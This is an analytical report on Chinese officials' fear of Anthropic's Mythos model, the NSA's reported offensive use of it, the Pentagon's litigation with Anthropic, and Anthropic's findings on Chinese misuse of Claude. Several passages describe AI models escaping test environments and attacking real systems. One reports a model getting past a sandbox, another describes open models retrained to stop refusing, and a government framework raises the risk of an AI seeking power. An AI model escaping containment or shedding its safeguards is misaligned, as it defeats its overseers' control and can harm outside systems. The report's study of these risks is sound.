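Chinese officials' fear of Mythos could be sincere but mistaken. An American agency could use the model to break into a Chinese network only if the model finds flaws that an attacker can use, the agency has access to the model and permission to attack with it, and the network runs software in which one of those flaws is still unpatched.

By August 2026 there was good public evidence that Mythos could find such flaws and that American agencies had it. Anthropic's rules for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations, though the terms on which intelligence agencies received Mythos were not public. Chinese networks almost certainly ran some of the affected software, but outsiders could not tell which ones were exposed. The idea that anyone had already used Mythos against China was, and remains, conjecture.

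### What American agencies did with Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA) matters most here. This Pentagon agency spies on foreign communications and networks and helps protect sensitive American ones. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads US Cyber Command, the military force that attacks and defends computer networks.

On April 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, but most organisations with access were searching their own systems for flaws.

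Firmer evidence of government access came from a lawsuit over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says neither side disputed that Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing Mythos, later gave government partners access, and stayed in frequent contact with agencies about using it "to advance U.S. objectives." The judge relied on news reports to name two agencies that had begun deploying the model, the NSA and NASA.

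According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the NSA first ran Mythos on its own systems, then used it to look for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began exploring offensive uses.

The most dramatic claim came from the tests on American government networks. On June 11, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, attributing this to Rudd. After The Economist repeated the quotation, social media users claimed that Anthropic's model had hacked the NSA. The journalist who wrote the article then explained that Mythos had been used alongside other tools in an authorised test, Tom's Hardware reported.

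An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account, which SecurityWeek carried in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. Warner spoke on the record but second-hand, and the official had a reason to play down weaknesses in American networks. In both accounts, Mythos found flaws in highly secure systems very quickly. A Chinese official would have little reason to assume that Beijing's networks were much better protected.

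A Financial Times report from early June, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, is closer to what Beijing feared. People familiar with the arrangement said the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help customise it. The sources expected the model to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations.

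The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* describes the operations as directed "against China and Iran", but the article says only that Mythos could be used to break into networks there, which is closer to what the sources said. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) adds that neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement.

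The account of the offensive work comes from anonymous sources, who expected China to be a target. But the Financial Times published its report two months before Bloomberg's article, so officials in Beijing could already have suspected from public reporting alone that the NSA might use Mythos against them.

### The federal ban on Anthropic

While the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

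Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms. The company refused the day before the deadline. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". The law that Hegseth first invoked defines this as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements".

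Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws:

| Government measure | Whom it restricted | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of February 27 | All federal agencies, with up to six months for some to phase out Anthropic's products | A California court suspended it on March 26 and ruled against the agencies that carried it out on August 27 |
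| Hegseth's order of February 27 | Military contractors, which could do no business of any kind with Anthropic | The California court suspended it on March 26 and found it unlawful on August 27 |
| Supply-chain designation under an older procurement law | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national security systems | The California court suspended it on March 26 and found it unlawful on August 27 |
| Supply-chain designation under a 2018 law | The Pentagon and its contractors, in their work for it | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend it on April 8 and upheld it on September 25 |

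In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government. The government had backed away from its claim that the company could tamper with models already in military use, and conceded that Anthropic's models were no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Lin also thought it odd that agencies wanted to work on Mythos with a company they said they feared as a saboteur.

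The Washington court ruled the other way by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work that the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Anthropic's models and bar them from defence work.

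On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

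Civilian agencies could use Mythos without defying Trump because the California court had suspended his order 12 days before Anthropic announced the model. The Next Web wrote in August that the government had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools, but by then the ban no longer applied to most agencies.

The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to explain, because the designation under the 2018 law still applied to the Pentagon. In early March the Pentagon had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That deadline fell in early September. The grace period could justify the continued use of older Claude models, but it is a weak justification for adopting a new one in April. Most likely, officials wanted Mythos badly enough to make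 an exception, whether formal or informal. Axios also thought the government's need for cybersecurity was outweighing its feud with Anthropic.

The ban should therefore have done little to reassure Beijing. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic placed too many limits on military use. The September ruling also allows the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic but doesn't require it to, so the NSA could keep using Mythos if its superiors agreed.

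### Anthropic's rules on offensive operations

Anthropic's disputed restrictions cover surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing, so they would not protect a Chinese ministry or power company from hackers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy that Anthropic's Pentagon partners had accepted by January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Commercial customers had to accept a stricter policy.

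That policy predates Mythos, and Anthropic may have agreed different terms with the NSA. But the Financial Times's sources said the company sent engineers to help with offensive use, which would be strange if it had forbidden such use.

Anthropic also has no technical way to enforce its rules on the Pentagon. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, gives each request a risk score, but the company cannot see the scores or the requests, and the system cannot block requests. Once the military has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. A closed model normally gives its developer much more control. Anthropic can cut off a bank that misuses Claude, for example, but it might never learn that a military customer had used a model against China. The engineers reportedly working inside the NSA might know more, depending on what the agency shows them.

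There is little sign that Anthropic would object to such an operation. On February 26, at the height of the dispute, Amodei said the company had never objected to particular military operations.

The US government has already decided in general terms that it wants offensive cyber power for a contest with China. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA* reports that Rudd, in written answers before he took command, listed preparing for the "pacing challenge" of China among his priorities. He also wrote that American commanders would need "potent offensive cyber capabilities." Neither statement authorises a particular attack. A decision to use Mythos on a Chinese target would almost certainly be secret, so outsiders can only guess whether anyone has made one.

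### What exclusion costs China's defenders

The officials' fear also depends on what software China runs. Chinese organisations use many of the operating systems, browsers and open-source programs in which Mythos Preview found flaws. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reports that the NSA has tested Mythos on Microsoft software as well. Mythos has almost certainly found flaws in some of the software China uses, but the administrators of a particular Chinese network may not know whether it has a particular unpatched flaw.

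Exclusion from Project Glasswing puts these organisations at a disadvantage even if the NSA never attacks them. Suppose an American bank with access to Mythos finds a serious flaw in a program that a Chinese bank also uses. The American bank can protect its own machines that day, for example by switching off the affected feature, while it reports the flaw and waits for a patch. The Chinese bank learns of the problem when the patch comes out, perhaps weeks later. Until then, it is exposed to any attacker who finds the same flaw. The patch then protects both banks equally, provided they install it.

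Most of the world's organisations, including most American ones, are in the Chinese bank's position. But the June expansion of Glasswing made China's exclusion more conspicuous. WinBuzzer reports that the expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. A Chinese electricity company could see foreign counterparts getting help that it could not get.

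Shared patches help only if whoever finds a flaw reports it. A company that wants its software fixed has good reason to do so, but an intelligence agency may prefer to keep the flaw secret for its own use. If the NSA found a flaw in Windows and didn't report it, Chinese users would stay exposed, but so would American companies and much of the US government, which gives the agency a strong reason to tell Microsoft.

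The reason to report flaws mostly disappears for software used mainly in China. Glasswing's members have no systems of their own to protect there, and the NSA wouldn't make Americans safer by reporting what it found. Exclusion from Mythos could therefore hurt China most through its domestic software, yet replacing foreign products with domestic ones is a natural response to fear of American technology. China can search that software with its own models, but those it had in August were weaker than the ones it has had since November.

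### Reasons to discount the fear

American hackers were a danger to China long before Mythos. Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, including defensive missions on allies' networks, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). It has also had a role in operations against Iran's nuclear facilities and in Venezuela. China has large cyber programmes too. Sutton (2026), a Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, told a House committee in April that two Chinese state-sponsored groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, had exploited both known and zero-day flaws in American infrastructure. She thought they were preparing to disrupt military logistics in a future conflict.

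Mythos therefore adds to a threat that both countries already live with, though it is hard to know how much. In June, more than 100 security experts wrote to the Trump administration that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks," SecurityWeek reports. The experts wanted Washington to lift its order restricting Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so they had a reason to play down the models' abilities. The NSA has skilled hackers and should gain less from the model than an amateur would. But skilled people are scarce, and a model that does weeks of their work in hours would let an agency go after more targets. Beijing had more reason to fear an increase in American operations than an entirely new kind of operation.

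No one has produced public evidence that Mythos was used against China. Few people are better placed to know than Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security. He named the model as a danger in September but did not allege that it had been used against China, as Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. His silence is only weak evidence that it wasn't, since the victim of a break-in can rarely tell which tool helped the intruder find the flaw. Spy agencies also tend to hide what they have detected, and Chen was writing shortly before a summit that Beijing wanted to go well. Martin adds that reports of software flaws had reached record levels by then without a matching rise in observed cyberattacks. That is mildly reassuring about crime, but successful espionage often goes unnoticed for years.

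China's complaint also looks less innocent because Chinese hackers have used American models themselves. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude. In September 2026 it described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several zero-day flaws in a major security product. Martin says two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, but he does not report any link between the group and the Chinese state. He also cites leaked documents that appear to describe a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure.

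This history weakens Beijing's claim to be a bystander, but it does not show that the fear was mistaken. If two students could use a model that Anthropic does not offer in China to help find new flaws, Chinese officials could reasonably expect much more from the NSA with Mythos and help from Anthropic's engineers.

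## How others retold the report in August 2026

Other outlets began retelling Bloomberg's article the day it came out. OODA Loop, an American site that summarises security news, reproduced the opening paragraph, so it is the best guide to the original wording. By 23:20 that night, InternetUA had published a long Ukrainian version taken from the news agency UNN. The Next Web, a European technology site, used the story to make its own argument. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard ran a summary, and India's Deccan Chronicle later repeated the main claims when it carried a Bloomberg follow-up.

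### What changed on the way

| Point | Bloomberg | Retelling | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials fear | Mythos and other American frontier models | "one closed American model" | The Next Web |
| How they react to Anthropic's refusal | They "question" it | They "resent" it | The Next Web |
| Who might use the models as weapons | Not stated | The United States | The Standard |
| Bessent's sanctions | A threat | Already imposed | InternetUA |
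| Washington's June order | Followed by a settlement | No mention that it ended | The Next Web |

Narrowing the fear to one model makes a better headline but changes the problem. If officials feared only Mythos, access to it might largely resolve their concern. A fear of every leading American model is harder to resolve, because that would take an agreement between governments or Chinese models good enough to find the same flaws first.

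Bloomberg's sources said only that the officials asked why Anthropic refuses them. "Resent" is a reasonable guess at how the officials felt, but they could also have been asking as an opening move in a negotiation.

The Standard's headline, "China fears US uses AI models as weapons", named the US and described the use as already happening. In the paragraph that OODA Loop reproduced, officials see only a potential for such models "to be used as an offensive weapon", and the paragraph doesn't specify who would use them. An American agency is the obvious candidate, especially after the Financial Times report on the NSA, though Reuters had reported in May that China was worried about bad actors more generally, which would include criminals.

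The Next Web called Mythos a system that China "cannot legally touch". By August that was wrong, or at least misleading, because Washington had lifted its order on June 30 and only Anthropic's terms still kept China out. Bloomberg had covered this. InternetUA described the June order and added that Anthropic temporarily switched the models off, then reached a settlement with the administration. Readers of The Next Web would probably conclude that Beijing's dispute over access was with the American government, but the officials were asking about Anthropic's decision.

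InternetUA's mistake about Bessent looks like a translation error. Under the literal Ukrainian wording, the sanctions would depend on AI developers discovering a theft, which makes little sense. Bloomberg presumably meant developers found to have stolen something. Otherwise InternetUA followed the original closely and kept details that shorter versions dropped, including Wu Xinbo's comments and the officials' talks with Alibaba about the risks of Chinese models.

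Retellings most often left out the sourcing. OODA Loop ended its item with a one-sentence summary that Beijing "is growing concerned" about American models. The summary did not mention that this came from unnamed people, so someone who read only that sentence would take an anonymous claim for an established fact. It would also be wrong to say that Chinese officials "raised" concerns on August 4. August 4 is the date of Bloomberg's article, which described private worry and did not report that any official had complained to Washington or Anthropic that day.

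InternetUA's long version includes no comment from Anthropic or China's foreign ministry. The ministry rebuked Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, on September 14, but *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) describes the rebuke as a response to an essay he wrote. It therefore does not confirm or deny what Bloomberg's sources said.

### Which side was anxious

Chinese state media had been portraying the Americans as the frightened side. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in June, attacked a policy paper that Anthropic had released on May 14, while Trump was in Beijing. Anthropic had described two possible futures for 2028, including one in which the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months over China and dominates AI rulemaking. The company advised Washington to take tougher measures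 to slow China's AI development, and the newspaper called the timing inexplicable.

Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators gave a similar explanation in late July for the AI talks planned around the September summit. They said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed new partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference.

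On August 7, three days after Bloomberg's article, *Washington's acute AI paradox* (China Daily, 2026) accused Americans of blaming China while distilling Chinese models themselves. It also complained that people in American politics were blaming Beijing, without evidence, for local opposition to data centres. Fox News had apologised on air after a regular guest, the investor Kevin O'Leary, alleged that Chinese money was funding such opposition in Utah.

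Beijing reportedly worried about hacking, while many Americans worried about losing a technological and commercial lead. A reading list from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, includes a second Bloomberg story from August 4, about Chinese models creating a "death zone" for American competitors.

Beijing had a reason to keep its worry quiet. Browne quotes Rush Doshi, a former Biden administration official, who thinks China wants to send the world two messages, "We are inevitable" and "Don't worry." Officials who admitted that an American model frightened them would undermine the first message. This partly supports The Next Web's contrast between what China says in public and what it fears in private.

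But the fear was already largely public. In June, Li (2026) wrote in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws without human help. Li is a senior figure at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the think tank that had published an essay citing Mythos in May. Zhou Hongyi of 360 was blunter about the threat later in June. The new information in Bloomberg's report was that officials shared the concern.

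The Next Web also wrote that the two superpowers now treat frontier models "the way they once treated missiles." Bloomberg had more mildly described AI as an increasingly unpredictable front in relations between the two countries. Three days before Bloomberg's article, Greminger (2026), who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, had objected to this kind of language in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. He was responding to Trump's remark that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period." He accepted that it might be useful to politicians to talk this way, but found it worrying when the risks were so extreme, and wanted the two countries to cooperate against them.

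The missile comparison can also support a case against early cooperation. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues from the history of nuclear weapons that credible talks on controlling AI must wait until Beijing has capabilities comparable to America's. The comparison puts China in the Soviet Union's place, and China's record of cyber espionage makes trust harder still. But Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when the American arsenal was still several times larger. Limited agreements can therefore come before parity, though the treaties that capped the two arsenals came later.

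### Can China champion open AI and fear a closed model?

The Next Web found it ironic that "the loudest champion of open AI" should most fear a closed American system. Bloomberg did not draw this irony itself, though its article included the facts behind it. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg wrote that open-weight models had let Beijing present itself as a leader in the wide use of AI, and also that Chinese officials had safety worries about Chinese models. The Next Web used the first point and left out the second. The second point weakens the irony, because a government already discussing the dangers of its own companies' models is not simply a champion of openness.

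The two positions are compatible, because fear of a powerful model controlled by one foreign company is a reason to want powerful AI available to everyone. Li came close to this argument in June, warning that power over AI was concentrating in a few technology giants and that this could intensify geopolitical competition. Li thought China could play a constructive role.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, made a more personal version of this argument in a blog post that went viral in September. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu imagines two extreme futures. In one, AI greatly improves everyone's standard of living. In the other, which he names after the video game Cyberpunk 2077, a few companies control most resources and everyone outside a tiny minority has only weak AI. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent the second, so he wants the most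 advanced AI supplied to everyone, openly and cheaply. Liu writes the low-level code that makes AI models run fast on chips, and he expects AI to match him at it within a year. He doesn't speak for the government, but his post is good evidence that people who build China's open models sincerely hold this view.

China was already promoting open models when The Diplomat (2025) described the policy, eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so exclusion from Mythos can't be why it took them up. American companies mostly kept their models closed and sold access, which let them control safety and retain customers. Beijing, short of the best chips, pushed open-weight software and rapid deployment instead. Mythos at most strengthened a preference China had already formed in response to its exclusion from advanced hardware.

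China needs a strong model of its own to protect its networks, but that model does not have to be open. This is also a gap in the argument that a country shut out of the best closed model should want open ones. If Moonshot or Z.ai had built something as good as Mythos by August and kept the weights secret, Chinese ministries could still have used it. Open weights matter much more to a country with no leading AI lab, which would otherwise depend on an American or a Chinese company. They also matter to ordinary Chinese organisations, most of which could use neither Mythos nor 360's Tulongfeng, which 360 had limited to selected partners.

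China also has reasons for openness that have little to do with fear. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing power. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines, so a lab with too few chips can still reach many users.

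Openness also wins influence. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, in *China’s AI Strategy*, compares it to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", which meant taking rural areas before cities. In Di's version, open models draw foreign developers and poorer countries towards China until the closed American companies are surrounded. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that Beijing's bid to lead AI governance would make little progress without impressive models that people around the world use.

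These motives make openness less idealistic than it sounds in China's speeches, but not inconsistent. American labs also mix principle with commercial interest, as in Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers.

### When the open model can hack

Beijing's harder problem is that publishing a model's weights gives everyone its hacking capabilities. The lab can no longer filter requests or cut off a customer, as Anthropic can with Fable 5, and users can retrain the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

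No lab had released an open Chinese model as strong as Mythos by August. Such a model would help the NSA very little, since the agency already had Mythos. Criminals and governments with weaker hackers would gain far more, and some of them would attack Chinese targets. They could also search for flaws in software used mainly inside China. Chinese defenders would get the model on the same day as the attackers, which is better than their position with Mythos. But an organisation that takes months to install patches would gain little and would face a larger number of capable attackers.

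In August 2026, OODA Loop's *kimi k3 is no reason for china panic* summarised a July opinion piece, which judged that Kimi K3 was a good model but probably lacked dangerous cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks.

In July, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* had already asked whether Beijing had any way to catch a Chinese model of Mythos's class before a lab published it, and whether Xi's commitment to open source would last. It discussed three possible policies: "Let It Rip", "China's Glasswing" and full nationalisation. It also discussed why Xi, in a speech at the Shanghai conference, had brought up the salt and iron debates of 81 BC, a famous argument at the Chinese court over state monopolies.

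China seemed to be moving towards the middle policy. The CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuantantian had proposed tiered access in late July, and in August Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds. A lab could use such a delay to let Chinese defenders search their own software before eventually releasing the weights, which would be a sensible compromise.

It would also weaken Beijing's complaint about Mythos, because China would be deciding who gets a dangerous model first. If China left out American companies, they could make the same complaint that Chinese officials were reportedly making about Anthropic.

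## Public accusations before the summit, August 30 to September 18

Bloomberg's August 4 report that Beijing feared American AI models cited unnamed sources. Between August 30 and September 13, a semi-official social media account, an official at China's internet regulator and the minister who runs the country's main spy agency all criticised American AI in public. Their complaints differed, and only the minister named Mythos.

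### Yuyuantantian's terms for talks

On August 30, Yuyuantantian, the CCTV-affiliated account, published a long post called "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The account identified the disease as certainty. It said Amodei sincerely believes that his company's safety standards are the world's, which leads Anthropic to collect people's data and make decisions for them. It also called the company a "monster" raised by the American system and accused it of buying influence over its own regulation, noting that Anthropic had spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 and had given $40 million to a group concerned with AI risk.

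The account set two conditions for substantive talks with Washington. The first was to separate real security threats from technological competition, with a line that "must be drawn jointly by all participating parties," according to the translation in Deccan Chronicle. It said the two countries could jointly test and restrict abilities that might do serious damage, but normal research and business should be free from secret interference. The second condition was that Washington prove its safety rules also bind American companies by investigating them, publishing the purpose and scope of their "identification mechanisms", and having outsiders audit them.

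The first condition is reasonable, since Washington and Anthropic both have commercial reasons to call a Chinese rival dangerous. The account could cite reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were negotiating to offer Kimi K3 on their cloud services as evidence that Chinese models were ordinary competitors. But a strong open-weight model is hard to classify because it can be both a cheap product and a hacking tool. Joint testing would help with such cases, and the account's willingness to consider it was more constructive than the rest of the post.

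The second condition was probably a bargaining position, because the two governments set up an AI dialogue within a month, which left almost no time to audit American companies. Bloomberg's story in Deccan Chronicle attributed both conditions to China. That is fair, since the account often signals official thinking, but China never formally issued the terms and so could drop them.

The post doesn't mention Mythos, and it refers to U.S. hacking only in a list of things the Pentagon had used Claude for. It is therefore good evidence that Beijing distrusted Anthropic, but it doesn't confirm that officials feared Mythos.

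### The charges against Claude Code

Yuyuantantian's technical charges concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on the programmer's computer and can read files and execute commands there. The tool has to send data to Anthropic's servers because the model runs on them. The dispute is over what it sends beyond the data the model needs, and how much it does without asking.

The most serious charge came from China's industry ministry, which had warned in July that Claude Code contained a "backdoor" that sent users' region and identity to remote servers without their consent. The term usually means a hidden way into a machine, whereas the ministry described data going out. Sending this data without consent can still be a serious breach of privacy, particularly for a company that handles secrets.

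Anthropic would also need to know users' region and identity to enforce its ban on Chinese users, which may explain much of the anger. The account complained that Anthropic treats users differently by location, and its demand about "identification mechanisms" seems aimed at the same practice. Anthropic has a legitimate reason to check whether customers are breaking its terms, but less excuse for doing so secretly, if that is what happened.

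Yuyuantantian took its other evidence from complaints on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In January, a developer outside China noticed Claude Code contacting a website every few seconds. Yuyuantantian says Anthropic gave the developer no substantive reply and did not explain what the site collected. Frequent contact is suspicious, but it doesn't show what was sent, and many programs regularly send their makers usage and error reports. Other developers found that Claude Code sent Anthropic a website's address before the user had agreed to visit it. Anthropic might do this to check the address against a list of dangerous sites, but it would still learn where the user was about to go.

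The last group of charges is about permission. Claude Code normally asks before it acts, but a user can turn this off with a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions". This is weak evidence that Anthropic overrides people's wishes, because the user has to choose the setting and its name is a warning. The charge is stronger against the automatic mode that Anthropic added in March, in which a built-in classifier estimates the risk of each action and decides what the tool may do. According to the account, this mode became the default on August 14, so users who never change their settings give up some control.

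Anthropic's documentation partly answers this charge. According to a passage the account itself cites, the software enforces permission rules, so no instruction to the model can change what the tool allows. If that is right, a user who forbids an action can rely on the ban even in automatic mode.

### What named officials said

Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the cybersecurity bureau at the Cyberspace Administration, was the first official to describe on the record something like the fear in Bloomberg's report. At a press conference on September 1, Wang listed five AI risks, according to CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). One was that some frontier models had become much better at finding software flaws, which made attacks easier and undermined defences built around patching. Wang also cited recent safety tests in which models had escaped their closed environments and attacked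 real outside systems.

The description fits Mythos, though Wang did not mention it. Another of the five risks was "technological hegemony", by which Wang meant certain countries using export controls to block supply chains and publishing false test reports to smear other countries' models.

On September 13, the Cyberspace Administration's journal, China Cyberspace, published a more specific article under the name and official titles of Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) translates the article's title as a call to build a comprehensive AI security barrier and promote the technology's healthy development.

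Chen listed six risks. He began with political security, warning that hostile forces could use AI to fabricate rumours cheaply and in large quantities. The second was a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber attack and defence. According to Martin, the other four were espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and alleged monopolies, the use of algorithms to make decisions in governing society, and AI's effect on military operations.

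Mythos appears under the second risk, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Chen saw the two models as signs that AI was making it much faster to find flaws and write malware, and easier to turn both into weapons. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now find flaws in bulk, link them into attacks automatically and carry out complex hacking tasks. He considered this a serious risk to China's critical information infrastructure but did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

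The warning about Mythos was a small part of a long policy article. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, announced the article with a headline about AI governance and a summary that mentioned neither model, while foreign outlets led with the two American models. Chen also had reason to stress foreign threats, since his ministry's job is to counter them. But he could have made the same argument without naming any product, as Wang had done, so he presumably wanted Americans to notice.

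### How much of Bloomberg's report Chen confirmed

| Bloomberg's claim, August 4 | What Chen wrote, September 13 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Officials worry about the hacking abilities of Mythos and other American frontier models | Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber show a rising danger to critical infrastructure | Confirmed |
| They think such models could serve as offensive weapons | AI makes it easier to weaponise flaws, and some countries can already automate attacks | Mostly confirmed, though he accused no country of an attack |
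| They question why Anthropic denies China access | He criticised export controls and "closed-source ecosystems" | Partly supported, as a general complaint |
| China wants a warm atmosphere and "win-win" AI talks | AI is an "international public good" | Compatible, but weak evidence |
| China is drafting responses but plans no immediate action against American developers | No such plans appear in Martin's or Stan's account | Not confirmed |

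Chen's article shows that by mid-September the worried officials included a minister. Bloomberg's report had left out how senior they were, which was one of its largest gaps. Chen also used an OpenAI model as his second example, which supports Bloomberg's description of a fear that went beyond Mythos over retellings that reduced it to one model.

But he wrote almost six weeks after Bloomberg's report, so his article can't establish what officials thought in early August. It also doesn't show that their anxiety was growing.

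The complaint about access is the least certain part. *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Chen also warned that foreign intelligence services use AI to gather trade secrets and personal data. A spy chief with that concern may not want Chinese organisations to use an American company's closed model. Zhou Hongyi of 360 had complained openly about exclusion from Mythos, but he was not an official.

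The attacks on Anthropic were compatible with a wish for a warm summit if Beijing thought it could criticise a company without offending Trump. Yuyuantantian did not mention him, and Anthropic was a fairly safe target because the White House had its own quarrels with the company.

Chen's criticism of closed models has some practical support. Colliander cites a Reuters report that Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse a July break-in because more restricted American models had been less useful. But Chinese models can be hard to control too. In August, Kimi K3 got past a test sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute.

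China's internet regulator worried about such behaviour before Mythos existed. Its 2024 framework considered that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The day after Chen's article appeared, the regulator issued a new version that treats loss of control as a core risk and focuses on AI agents and robots, according to Martin. The framework is not legally binding.

### Anthropic's findings on Chinese users

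Anthropic had published accusations of its own on September 10, three days before Chen's article, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The company described misuse of Claude that it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Of its six weapons cases, three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also covers four Chinese surveillance operations:

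| Subject | What the users did with Claude | Whom Anthropic suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-torpedo weapon | Drafted a specification for the system that aims and times it, and a proposal of more than 200 pages | Someone associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer hoping to supply the navy |
| Electronic warfare | Built about 16 software modules to plan the jamming of radars and air defences | A researcher linked to institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences |
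| Microwave and other directed-energy weapons | Gathered public information on foreign weapons and their suppliers | A self-described defence intelligence writer with a team of three |
| Uyghurs in Syria | Profiled people from chat messages and tried to recruit informants | A contractor for state security (low confidence) |
| Religious groups | Compiled files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | A government-aligned intelligence operation |
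| Dissidents and petitioners | Wrote daily reports and picked out ten private citizens for "control" | Users linked to city police and state security |
| Public opinion | Turned 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into official briefings | A contractor with government clients (medium confidence) |

*Tom's Hardware*'s "Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude" counted only two military and two surveillance programmes, so Anthropic's own document is the better source.

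The electronic-warfare case is the most alarming. The user went through 12 versions of the software and partway through changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air bases and Patriot missile batteries. The software ranked targets by value and vulnerability and worked out which to suppress first. Anthropic cautioned that its counts of the weapons named in the chats reflect the user's interests and don't measure what the software could do. The user also ran another AI model on an internal network and connected it to the software, so banning the user from Claude would probably not end the project.

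The Chinese-speaking hackers in Hunan were a separate case. They used an American model to target about fifty organisations, and one of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-day vulnerabilities in a month. Anthropic called this espionage, but it also reported that the victims of the group's hands-on break-ins were all inside China, which is odd for a state spy team. One of the students in the group had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another, which may be a simpler explanation than espionage.

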